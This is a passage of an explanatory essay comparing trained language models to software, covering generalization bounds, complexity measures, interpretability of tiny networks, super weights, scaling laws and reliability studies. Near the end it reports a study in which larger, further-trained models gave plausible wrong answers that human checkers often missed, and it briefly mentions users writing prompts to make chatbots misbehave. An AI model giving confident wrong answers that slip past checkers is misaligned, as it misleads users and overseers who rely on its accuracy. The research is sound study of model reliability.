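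This version gives different results for the two networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. Someone who has the images and a network that memorised 50,000 random labels can recover all the labels by running the network, so the network's description must nearly always contain at least 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a gap of 1.07, which guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. A network that has learned from real labels may have a much shorter description. For a network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a limit of 16.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, on the error on images from the same collection. The formula above would give a limit that low only if the network's description were no longer than about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

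### Where the dispute stands

Wilson concludes that deep learning never required a new theory, because bounds of this kind have existed for decades. The approach combines a model flexible enough to fit almost anything with a preference for simple fits. Wilson's example is a polynomial with 150 powers of x, trained with a penalty that grows steeply for the higher powers. It fits smooth curves to smooth data but can still fit pure noise.

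In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues questioned how much this explains. In the classical theory, low capacity guarantees a small gap whatever the data are like. The compression bounds give a small gap only if the networks that fit the data also have short codes, which depends on the data. Code length also depends on the coding scheme, since a different scheme could give the same network a long code. The researchers conclude that calling a network simple does not by itself explain why it predicts well.

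This seems a fair objection to the explanation, but it does not affect the guarantee. If the code was fixed before anyone saw the data and the file turns out to be small, the limit holds, even if no one knows why the file is small. The dependence on the code matters more when the description is short. Wilson replies that a program for translating one general-purpose code into another takes kilobytes at most. That is negligible next to the 35 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter network at 4 bits each, but it would void a guarantee based on a 500-byte description.

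### Tokens are not independent examples

The calculation that gave 0.08 counted each of the 15 trillion tokens as an independent example, which they are not. Once a news report has named a minister, the surname is easy to predict when it recurs, so those later tokens provide little new evidence. Whole documents are closer to independent, but if the average document has 1,000 tokens, there are only 15 billion of them, and the formula gives a gap of 2.5, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

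*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained meaningful limits on errors on new data, even for models with more than 800 million parameters, by counting each document as one data point. The limits improved as the models grew, but they required extreme compression of the models. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, so a guarantee about them is of limited interest.

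Lotfi and colleagues went back to counting tokens, but they limited the average loss the network would have if each next token in the training data were drawn again from the process that produced the text, with the preceding text held fixed. The network's actual loss on a token may be above or below its average over such redraws, but the expected difference, given everything that came before, is zero. Sums of these differences obey an inequality very similar to Hoeffding's even though the tokens depend on one another. The other obstacle is that a language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Mixing each prediction with a small amount of random guessing limits the loss.

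With 1.2 trillion tokens, this gave meaningful limits for models up to LLaMA2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, only by rounding the parameters to between 2 and 4 bits. "Meaningful" is a weak standard here, since it means only that the guaranteed loss is better than the loss from guessing every token at random.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the limit by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. When the variation is small, the largest part of the limit shrinks in proportion to bits per token instead of to its square root. In their example, with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap is at most about 1.8. The training loss is about 2, so the loss on new data is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing.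 A loss of 2 corresponds to being as unsure as someone choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The guarantee is therefore a good deal worse than the training performance but much better than random guessing among all 50,000 tokens.

This calculation depends on the number of parameters only through its ratio to the number of tokens, so the main term stays the same if developers add data in proportion as their networks grow. Finzi and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, an open family with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, though they left out the largest because rounding damaged it too much. The limit improved with size because larger models had less variable losses and lost less accuracy when rounded.

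They also estimated how much information a network has taken from its data without looking at its parameters. Roughly, they took each token's loss when training reached it, subtracted the finished network's loss on that token, and added up the differences. The total grew approximately as the square root of the parameter count. For the Pythia models it was larger than the rounded file size, so it gave a weaker limit, but the trend suggests that it would become smaller than the file size somewhere above 20 billion parameters.

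### Size divided by exposure

These bounds resemble N/(e·t), Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case failure rate for software. The comparison below is informal and is not a result from either field.

| | Program in use | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of faults at release, N | Bits in the network's code, b |
| Exposure | Period of use, t, with every fault repaired when it causes a failure | Training examples, m |
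| What the bound limits | Average failure rate | Gap between training error and error on new examples |
| Exposure needed to halve the limit | Twice as much | Four times as much, under the simple formula |

Both formulas divide size by an amount of exposure, so neither ten million lines of code nor 70 billion parameters is safe or unsafe by itself. The result depends on how much relevant experience there has been for each line or parameter. The missile software would have had almost none. Language models are trained on trillions of tokens before anyone uses them, which is a large part of why size is a weaker objection to them than to a program on its first day.

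Repairs drive a program's failure rate towards zero, but a network can have a tiny gap between its errors on training examples and new ones while both errors are large. The gap also shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so reducing it from 0.08 to 0.001 for the 70-billion-parameter network would take about 6,500 times as many tokens.

Testing the finished network is much easier and, as with programs, does not require accounting for size. If developers test it once on a million independent examples kept out of training, the formula no longer includes b, and at 99 per cent confidence the true error is at most 0.0015 above the test error.

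But all these limits concern averages. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a million, this adds 0.000001 to its average error, which is 80,000 times smaller than the gap of 0.08. Yet a network that answers a billion questions a day would do it a thousand times daily. The usual loss also doesn't measure harm. It depends only on the probability the model assigned to the next token, so a wrong digit in a drug dose can count the same as a wrong digit in a football score.

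The limits also apply only to inputs like the earlier ones. Baum and Haussler assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, just as N/(e·t) holds only if a program's use does not change. The token-based bounds are narrower still, since they cover only new continuations of passages in the training data. Finzi and colleagues add that predicting the next token of natural text well is different from writing good text. Developers also train chatbots further after this stage, and Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of Meta's models had weaker guarantees on the original prediction task. Some users then write prompts to make a chatbot misbehave, much as Parnas's enemy would have designed decoys. Another trillion tokens of ordinary web text would lower the bound but provide hardly any evidence about how a chatbot responds to those prompts.

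## How much there is to understand in a network

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly objected that nobody can explain the numbers inside a language model. The bounds on average error do not address this objection, because a network can make few errors and still be impossible to explain. How hard a network is to explain depends on its design complexity, meaning the number of distinct, interacting decisions that must be right, and that somebody must understand, before anyone can know that the network does its job. If that number grows in proportion to the parameter count, there is little hope of explaining a network with 405 billion parameters. Software engineers have tried to measure design complexity in programs since the 1970s, with mixed success.

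### Counting decisions in a program

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, counted a program's decisions instead of its lines. The method starts with a drawing of the program as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each way of getting from one step to the next. With e edges and n nodes, the cyclomatic number of a single routine is

v = e − n + 2

(For p separate routines, the last term is 2p.) This is the leap-year test with its fault corrected, written out as a graph:

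```
A  does 4 divide the year?      yes: go to B    no: go to E
B  does 100 divide the year?    yes: go to C    no: go to D
C  does 400 divide the year?    yes: go to D    no: go to E
D  leap = 1                     go to F
E  leap = 0                     go to F
F  end
```

It has eight edges and six nodes, so v = 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. That is one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions, and it is also the number of independent paths testers should try. The years 2023, 2024, 2100 and 2000 cover all four. The faulty version with `if` and `else` has only one decision, so its cyclomatic number is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The one-line version does the same thing by arithmetic, and its cyclomatic number is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so programs that behave identically can have different cyclomatic numbers. The faulty programs also look simpler than the correct one because they lack two of the decisions the job requires.

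Short programs can be very hard to test. A program with 25 `if` statements in a row fits on a page and has a cyclomatic number of 26, but it may have 2^25, or about 33.5 million, routes through it. A National Bureau of Standards guide to the method (1982) has a section on how short programs can be complex and long ones relatively simple. In ordinary code, though, length and cyclomatic number mostly rise together. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in a software library, with an R² of 0.925, and calls the two measures "almost interchangeable".

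Larger programs also seem to be built from parts much like those of smaller ones. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) cites a finding that methods (Java's subroutines) have about the same cyclomatic numbers in large projects as in small ones. Its own data show about five calls per method, regardless of project size. By this measure, the number of connections between parts grows in proportion to the number of parts.

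Line counts work this well partly because hardly any two parts of a program are alike, as Brooks observed, so an extra line tends to reflect part of another decision.

### Identical layers with different contents

The architecture of a neural network is much more repetitive than a program. About half a dozen whole numbers determine the structure of Llama, whose 126 layers all follow the same plan. Parnas attributed the reliability of computer hardware to this kind of repetition. But the repeated parts of an adding circuit are identical, whereas each of Llama's layers has its own 3.19 billion parameters, and someone who understood the tenth layer would still know very little about the eleventh. His point therefore applies to the architecture but not to the trained network.

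But the parameters need not all be separate decisions. A network with two hidden units can compute "exclusive or" with nine parameters, and a network with 1,000 hidden units can do the same job with 4,001. The larger network may have hundreds of units doing what one could do. Researchers have tried to find out how many parameters do distinct work by removing them, by rounding them, and by measuring how much data a network can store.

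### Removing, rounding and filling

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta has roughly halved the memory its Llama models need by rounding their parameters, and that removing about half of a model's weights can roughly double its speed on suitable chips. It also cites an experiment on adapting RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to a new task. Adjusting the model along only 200 directions gave about 90 per cent of the performance achieved by adjusting every parameter. Those 200 numbers describe only the change, so they are useless without the original model, and Urdshals and colleagues consider it unclear how they relate to the complexity of the whole model.

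These results show that a network needs fewer bits than its file contains, but storing it in fewer bits does not necessarily reduce the number of decisions in it. Rounding the weight 0.687 to 0.7, for example, saves bits but keeps the connection, and somebody still has to explain what that connection is for.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They used random data to measure how much the models could store. Random data have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added data, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate Llama could store 182 gigabytes, about 1/400 of the size of the text it was trained on.

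Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes the same kind of test on another family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and gives about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments with invented biographies, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. So the rate depends on the model and its training, but within one family the amount stored is roughly proportional to the parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from how many facts they have stored.

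The parameter count is therefore a reasonable measure of how many facts a network can store. But facts are a poor example of design complexity, because they hardly interact. Anyone can check one entry in a telephone directory of a million entries without looking at the others, and one wrong number does not affect the rest, whereas the lines of a million-line program often depend on one another. A network also does not use all its capacity for facts. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full, and that this memorisation fell as they began to learn general patterns. Two networks of the same size could therefore contain very different mixtures of separate facts and program-like structure.

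### What a parameter costs

A standard statistical measure of a model's complexity is the number of bits needed to write down its parameters. With n examples, the data determine a parameter to within roughly 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes about ½ × log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for a million examples. A model with d parameters therefore has a complexity of about (d/2) × log₂ n bits.

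This assumes that the data determine every parameter. In a network they usually do not, because many different settings of the parameters give the same outputs. The statistician Sumio Watanabe worked out what to use instead, a number λ called the learning coefficient, which takes the place of d/2:

complexity cost ≈ λ × log₂ n

The coefficient λ measures how quickly good settings become rarer as the required fit gets better. The share of all possible settings with a loss within ε of the lowest possible loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks.

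Suppose that the model is y = abx, with two parameters a and b between 0 and 1, and that y does not really depend on x, so the true slope is zero. In suitable units the excess loss is (ab)², so a setting is good enough if ab is less than √ε. On a square with sides a and b, those settings cover an area of

√ε × (1 + ln(1/√ε))

If ε is 0.0001, the area is 0.01 × 5.6 = 0.056. If ε is 100 times smaller, the area is 0.001 × 7.9 = 0.0079, about a seventh as large.

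In a model with an excess loss of a² + b², the two parameters matter separately. Its good settings fill a quarter of a circle with radius √ε, which has an area of 0.785 × ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes this area 100 times smaller too, so λ is 1, the usual d/2. For y = abx, the area shrank by a factor of 7, and this factor approaches 10, the square root of 100, as ε shrinks further, so λ is ½. For ε = 0.000001, picking out a good setting takes about 20 bits in the ordinary model and 7 bits in y = abx.

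This makes sense because only the product of a and b affects the output, so the model is no more complex than y = cx, which has one parameter. The coefficient can be lower still. If the model is y = a²x and the true slope is zero, the excess loss is a⁴ and λ is ¼, so the single parameter counts as half a parameter. If the true slope is 0.25 instead, λ is ½ again. The complexity of a trained network therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on its architecture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting networks, adds that estimates of λ can differ between models trained in different ways even when their training losses are similar.

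The coefficient λ also avoids the objection that description length depends on the coding scheme. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes a proof that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameter coordinates near the trained values.

### Estimates for real models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes the region around one trained network's parameters. They move the parameters slightly at random, favouring moves that keep the loss low, and average how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. They also rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded how many different values per parameter the model still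 needed. Over long stretches of training, the two quantities rose together almost linearly (R² = 0.98).

The theory predicts this, since a network with a higher coefficient should tolerate less rounding. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities tend to rise during training, and any two steadily rising quantities are likely to lie close to a line when plotted against each other.

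A more serious problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, for models with millions or billions of parameters. With a coefficient of 500 and a trillion training tokens, the complexity cost would be 500 × 40 = 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, about a page of text. A language model that can name the capital of nearly every country plainly contains more information than that. Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistic values among the method's unsolved problems, along with its sensitivity to settings the researcher has to choose.

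Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found one likely cause. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the usual random moves changed each weight by several times its typical size. This altered the model's predictions, so the method no longer measured the surroundings of the trained network. When Ji and colleagues kept the moves small enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate became a count of the directions in which the loss rises steeply. This count is one version of the effective dimension, the number of parameters or combinations of parameters that the data determine.

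However, the count depends on how fine a difference one cares about. A direction in which the loss has curvature μ counts as cμ/(1 + cμ) of a parameter, where a larger c takes finer differences into account. Suppose a network has three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01. If c is 1, the total is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5 parameters, and if c is 100, it is 2.5. If every direction were either steep or flat, the total would stay nearly constant over a wide range of c. Pythia had no gap between steep and flat directions, and raising c from 10,000 to a million multiplied the count by about fifteen, so the network has no single number of effective parameters.

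Ji and colleagues also tested whether the estimates identify the parts of the network that matter. They removed each of its 144 components in turn and measured the damage. When the task was to supply the right closing bracket for a string of nested brackets, the ranking by estimated coefficient matched the ranking by damage fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

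### Explaining small networks completely

A more direct way to find out how much there is to understand in a network is to try to understand all of it. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a set of internal numbers after each. The program tried to replace these numbers with whole numbers, listed how the network moved from one internal state to the next, and searched for a formula that reproduced the list. It produced working Python code for 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, so the parameters of those networks amounted to a short program. The method failed on the other 30, although people can write short programs for those tasks too.

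The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller test cases with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It concentrates on recurrent networks that have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which takes one line of Python, `x.index(sorted(x)[-2])`. ARC counts a network as explained if somebody can work out from the parameters how often it gives the right answer, without running it on examples. ARC also used what it had learned to try to build a better network by hand for each case.

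| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the hand-built version | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more units | No |

The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC showed that the network with ten parameters picks it by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions of the plane the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, the answer is correct as long as the right coefficient is larger. The line where the two inputs are equal runs through the other two regions, so the coefficients there have to match. In the trained network they match to about one part in 2,048, and this mismatch accounts for its one error in 13,000.

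ARC then counted what had to be true for this explanation to hold, at one bit for each yes-or-no fact. The signs of the ten parameters account for 10 bits, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 accounts for another 4. The four comparisons add 4 bits and the two near-matches add 11 bits each, for a total of 40. By comparison, storing the parameters at 32 bits each would take 320 bits.

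The same region-by-region method fails for longer sequences because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length, so the explanation would soon need far more bits than the parameters contain. For the network with 432 parameters, ARC looked for patterns instead, and worked out what five of its 16 internal units do. One holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected. A volunteer who took up the challenge found that switching off almost any unit badly damaged the accuracy, so the unexplained units can't be ignored. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still called such models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

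The one-line program describes what the network should do, but the network gives a different answer in 4.7 per cent of cases, and a full explanation has to account for those too. The fault in the leap-year test is in one place, and somebody who reads the program can see which years it affects. The network's errors, by contrast, come from many approximate relations between parameters, none of which is a mistake by itself.

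A programmer would consider 432 lines of code a trivial amount, but trained networks seem much harder to understand per parameter than programs are per line, and a small network offers less reassurance than a small program does. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since programmers write code for other people to read and these networks weren't trained to be readable.

### Networks trained to be readable

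Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did ask for something close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks they had written, such as deciding whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, they cut the network down to the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss.

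The researchers explained three circuits by hand, spending roughly a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has begun, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and a later part of the network copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. These parts have 41 connections to the network in total, so the other 32 are used for whatever else the parts do.

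The circuit for nested lists chose between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The researchers confirmed this in tests and found that ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Parnas had warned that trials provide little evidence about unusual inputs, but here the researchers could predict an error on such inputs because they understood the circuit.

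But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and they do not expect the method to reach the most capable systems. They also acknowledge that large models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

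When they made the network larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, adding only zeros, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. Each unit had fewer connections, because more units shared the same number of them. The network therefore became easier to understand even though its parameter count went up.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This is not true of ordinary dense models, where the same weight can be part of many circuits and do something different in each.

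### An upper limit on complexity

The parameter count sets an upper limit on several of these measures. The learning coefficient can be at most half the parameter count. A network can store at most a few bits per parameter, and ARC points out that training cannot have put more bits of selection into a network than its weights take up. The parameter count sets no lower limit on these measures, because an engineer can always add parameters that do nothing. Llama may therefore contain much less to understand than 405 billion separate decisions. Even a tiny fraction of that could be too much to understand, though, given how little it took to defeat ARC.

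In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no standard way to measure a program's complexity, and no standard measure exists for neural networks today. Storage per parameter counts facts but not the interactions between them. The learning coefficient counts the directions that the data determine but doesn't show what those directions are for. Circuit size does count connections between parts, but only for one task at a time, and only after someone has removed the rest of the network.

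ARC's count of bits comes closest to design complexity, because it counts what must be true of the parameters for the network to do its job. But calculating it requires already having an explanation of the network, and ARC has managed this only for networks with up to 32 parameters. People therefore can't use it to predict how hard a larger network will be to understand.

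## Whether larger networks fail more often

A network's parameter count is a poor measure of how hard the network is to understand, but it might predict how often the network fails. According to the size argument, the number of faults in a program grows roughly in proportion to its length. To test whether the same is true of networks, one first has to decide what counts as a fault in a network.

### Looking for the faults

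Anyone who knows the calendar can find the wrong line in the leap-year test, but an individual parameter in a neural network can't be wrong in this way, because nobody intended it to have a particular value.

Different training examples pull the same parameter in different directions, as in the nine-parameter network, and training ends when these pulls roughly balance, though the individual pulls remain. So it is useless to call a parameter faulty whenever a different value would improve the network's answer to some example, because nearly every parameter would qualify.

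Behaviour is a better starting point. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Bias is the part of the error that remains in the average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. For coding tasks, they scored an attempt 1 if the code passed a test and 0 if it failed. If attempts pass with probability p, then

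1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left side is the error, and the right side is the squared bias plus the variance. A model that fails the test every time has an error of 1, all of it from bias. A model that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance.

Bias is more like a software fault than variance is, because the same input gives the same wrong result each time, as the leap-year test does for 2100. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers wanted. The second gap corresponds to a wrong specification in software.

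One could say that a network has a fault wherever there is a kind of input it consistently gets wrong. Nobody can count such faults by going through the parameters, but people can count failures, so the testable prediction is that larger networks fail more often.

### The few parameters that matter most

The short argument against missile defence also included the claim that a single mistake in the wrong place could be enough to make the system fail. Most of a language model's parameters are not in such a place. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed 30 to 50 per cent of a model's weights without retraining it, and its performance did not collapse. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports a similar result for models that turn text into numerical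 summaries. These models lost little performance when researchers removed 30 to 50 per cent of the model, but got sharply worse as the number of remaining parameters approached a billion.

A very few parameters are exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single parameter to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text. Removing one such "super weight" raised perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, about a thousandfold and cut scores on test questions to the level of guessing. According to Apple, where the work was done, removing thousands of other unusually large weights from the same model, some larger than the super weight, did little harm. The super weight is usually in an early layer, where it produces a very large value that later layers carry forward whatever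 the input. This value holds down the probability of common words such as "the", and without it those words become so likely that they displace others.

Apple lists between one and six super weights in each of nine models, and the number does not consistently rise with model size. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, has six, Llama 30B has three and Llama 2 13B has one. A memory error that sets a random parameter to zero is much less likely to hit a super weight in Llama 30B than in Phi-3-mini. But more errors can occur in a larger model because it takes up more memory, so the expected number of disastrous hits depends on the number of super weights, not on the total number of parameters.

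Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, close to the 50,000 expected from blind guessing in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Removing the largest-magnitude weights from five other models had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or magnitude may be the wrong way to look for them, as Apple's finding about larger weights suggests. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post for the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Three had no single critical weight, but a fourth, Qwen3-MoE, did.

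A network needs its super weights to work, so they are not faults. They are also a poor place to make repairs. Subramanian and colleagues further trained a smaller OLMo model on a four-choice science quiz, on which it initially scored 61 per cent. When they adjusted only the 4,096 weights of greatest magnitude, the score fell to 26 per cent, about what guessing gives. When they adjusted the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, it rose to 64 per cent. Unlike finding the faulty line in a program, finding a network's most influential weights does not show what to change.

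### Average error falls with size

If larger networks had more faults, in any sense that shows up often in their behaviour, then their average error should rise with size. It falls. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, and people often call it the Chinchilla law. It predicts the loss L of a language model from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

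L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little data. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to a model with 10 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and to four variations. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N × D.

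| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 20 billion | 200 billion | 2 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 2.10 |
| 10 billion | 400 billion | 2 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 2.08 |
| 20 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.05 |
| 20 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 2.16 |

Doubling the parameters alone lowers the loss by 0.03. Developers who double their parameters usually add data too, and doubling both lowers the loss by 0.08, but more than half of that comes from the data. In the last row the computation stays the same, so the larger model is trained on half the data and does worse than the smaller one. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) makes the general point that under a fixed budget more parameters mean less data, so a developer cannot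 decide how large a model to build from the effect of doubling only one of them.

The formula has held up fairly well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the 2022 fitting procedure as widely used. According to *Skaling* (2026), the formula accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in loss across several large sets of training runs, though a formula that includes an interaction between parameters and data usually fits better and predicts larger runs better. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) refitted the formula to 117 models trained on program text and got an average error of 1.03 per cent, against 0.82 per cent for a newer formula. But the two formulas give different estimates of the unavoidable loss on code, about 0.2 for the older one and zero for the newer one.

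The constants are less certain than the general shape. If every model in a study has 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and the fit can barely separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for models trained on Wikipedia, the fitted value of A was 239 when the runs varied this ratio and about 4.3 million when they did not. A chart that shows larger models doing better is therefore weak evidence of how much the extra parameters contributed, unless some of the runs changed the parameters and the data separately.

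### Easy questions

Larger networks can fail less often on average and still have some failures that never go away, which matter to users who rely on a model for simple jobs. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty below which models always answer correctly. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and small text-editing jobs, asking each question in 15 natural wordings. They rated each question's difficulty by how often they expected an average person to get it wrong, and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant, which includes refusals and replies that do not address the question.

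Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording, but they still got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model got as many as 60 per cent of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The models also became less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers often missed these errors.

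Parameter count probably explains only some of this. The "raw" models had learned only to predict text, while the others had further training to follow instructions or please users. The further-trained models avoided questions less often and failed more often. Nine of them, six in the BLOOM family and three in the LLaMA family, have a raw counterpart with the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the differences within those pairs. The four raw GPT-3 models are close to a controlled comparison of sizes, because they range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 500, and all learned from 300 billion tokens.

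These models date from 2020 to 2023, and today's are far better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and across the versions in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

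The best models could solve every family within four attempts, so they lacked consistency rather than ability. Requiring many successes at once lowers the score in the same way as Dijkstra's p^N. Kelly and colleagues wrote each family around a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

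Zhou and colleagues found that models get more questions wrong as people find them harder, so people might avoid some of the remaining failures by giving a model only questions they find easy themselves. But *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) found no such agreement across whole exams. It compared marks on 18 Vietnamese school exams. The ranking by students' average marks had a correlation of 0.04 with the ranking for a 27-billion-parameter model, and 0.02 with that for a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. Students found the 2025 mathematics paper the hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the larger model got full marks on it. Tripling the parameters did not bring the model's difficulties any closer to the students', though 18 exams allow only a coarse comparison.

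The number of failures can also rise as the failure rate falls, because people use a more reliable model more. Zhou and colleagues point out that early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them to add. Later models can add 50-digit numbers, so people began to rely on them as calculators, and a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" then did some harm. If a larger model fails a tenth as often but people use it a hundred times as much, there will be ten times as many failures.

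### Consistency and size

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail on purpose, and asked each model how confident it was. Over those two years accuracy rose a great deal, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly, moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research tasks.

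Calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its success rate), robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run.

Another part of the explanation may be how they measure consistency. A task that a model completes with probability p scores (2p − 1)², and the scores are averaged over tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. No successes also score 1, because the model behaved the same way each time. A weak model that always fails a hard task therefore scores higher than a stronger one that succeeds four times out of five, although almost anyone would prefer the stronger model. The measure is useful to somebody who already knows which tasks the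 model can do.

Hägele and colleagues compared sizes more cleanly, because the Qwen3 models they used share one design and go up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped multiple-choice questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty, and asked each model every question at least 30 times. Error fell with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, bias made up a larger share of the remaining error on easy questions, while variance made up a larger share on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

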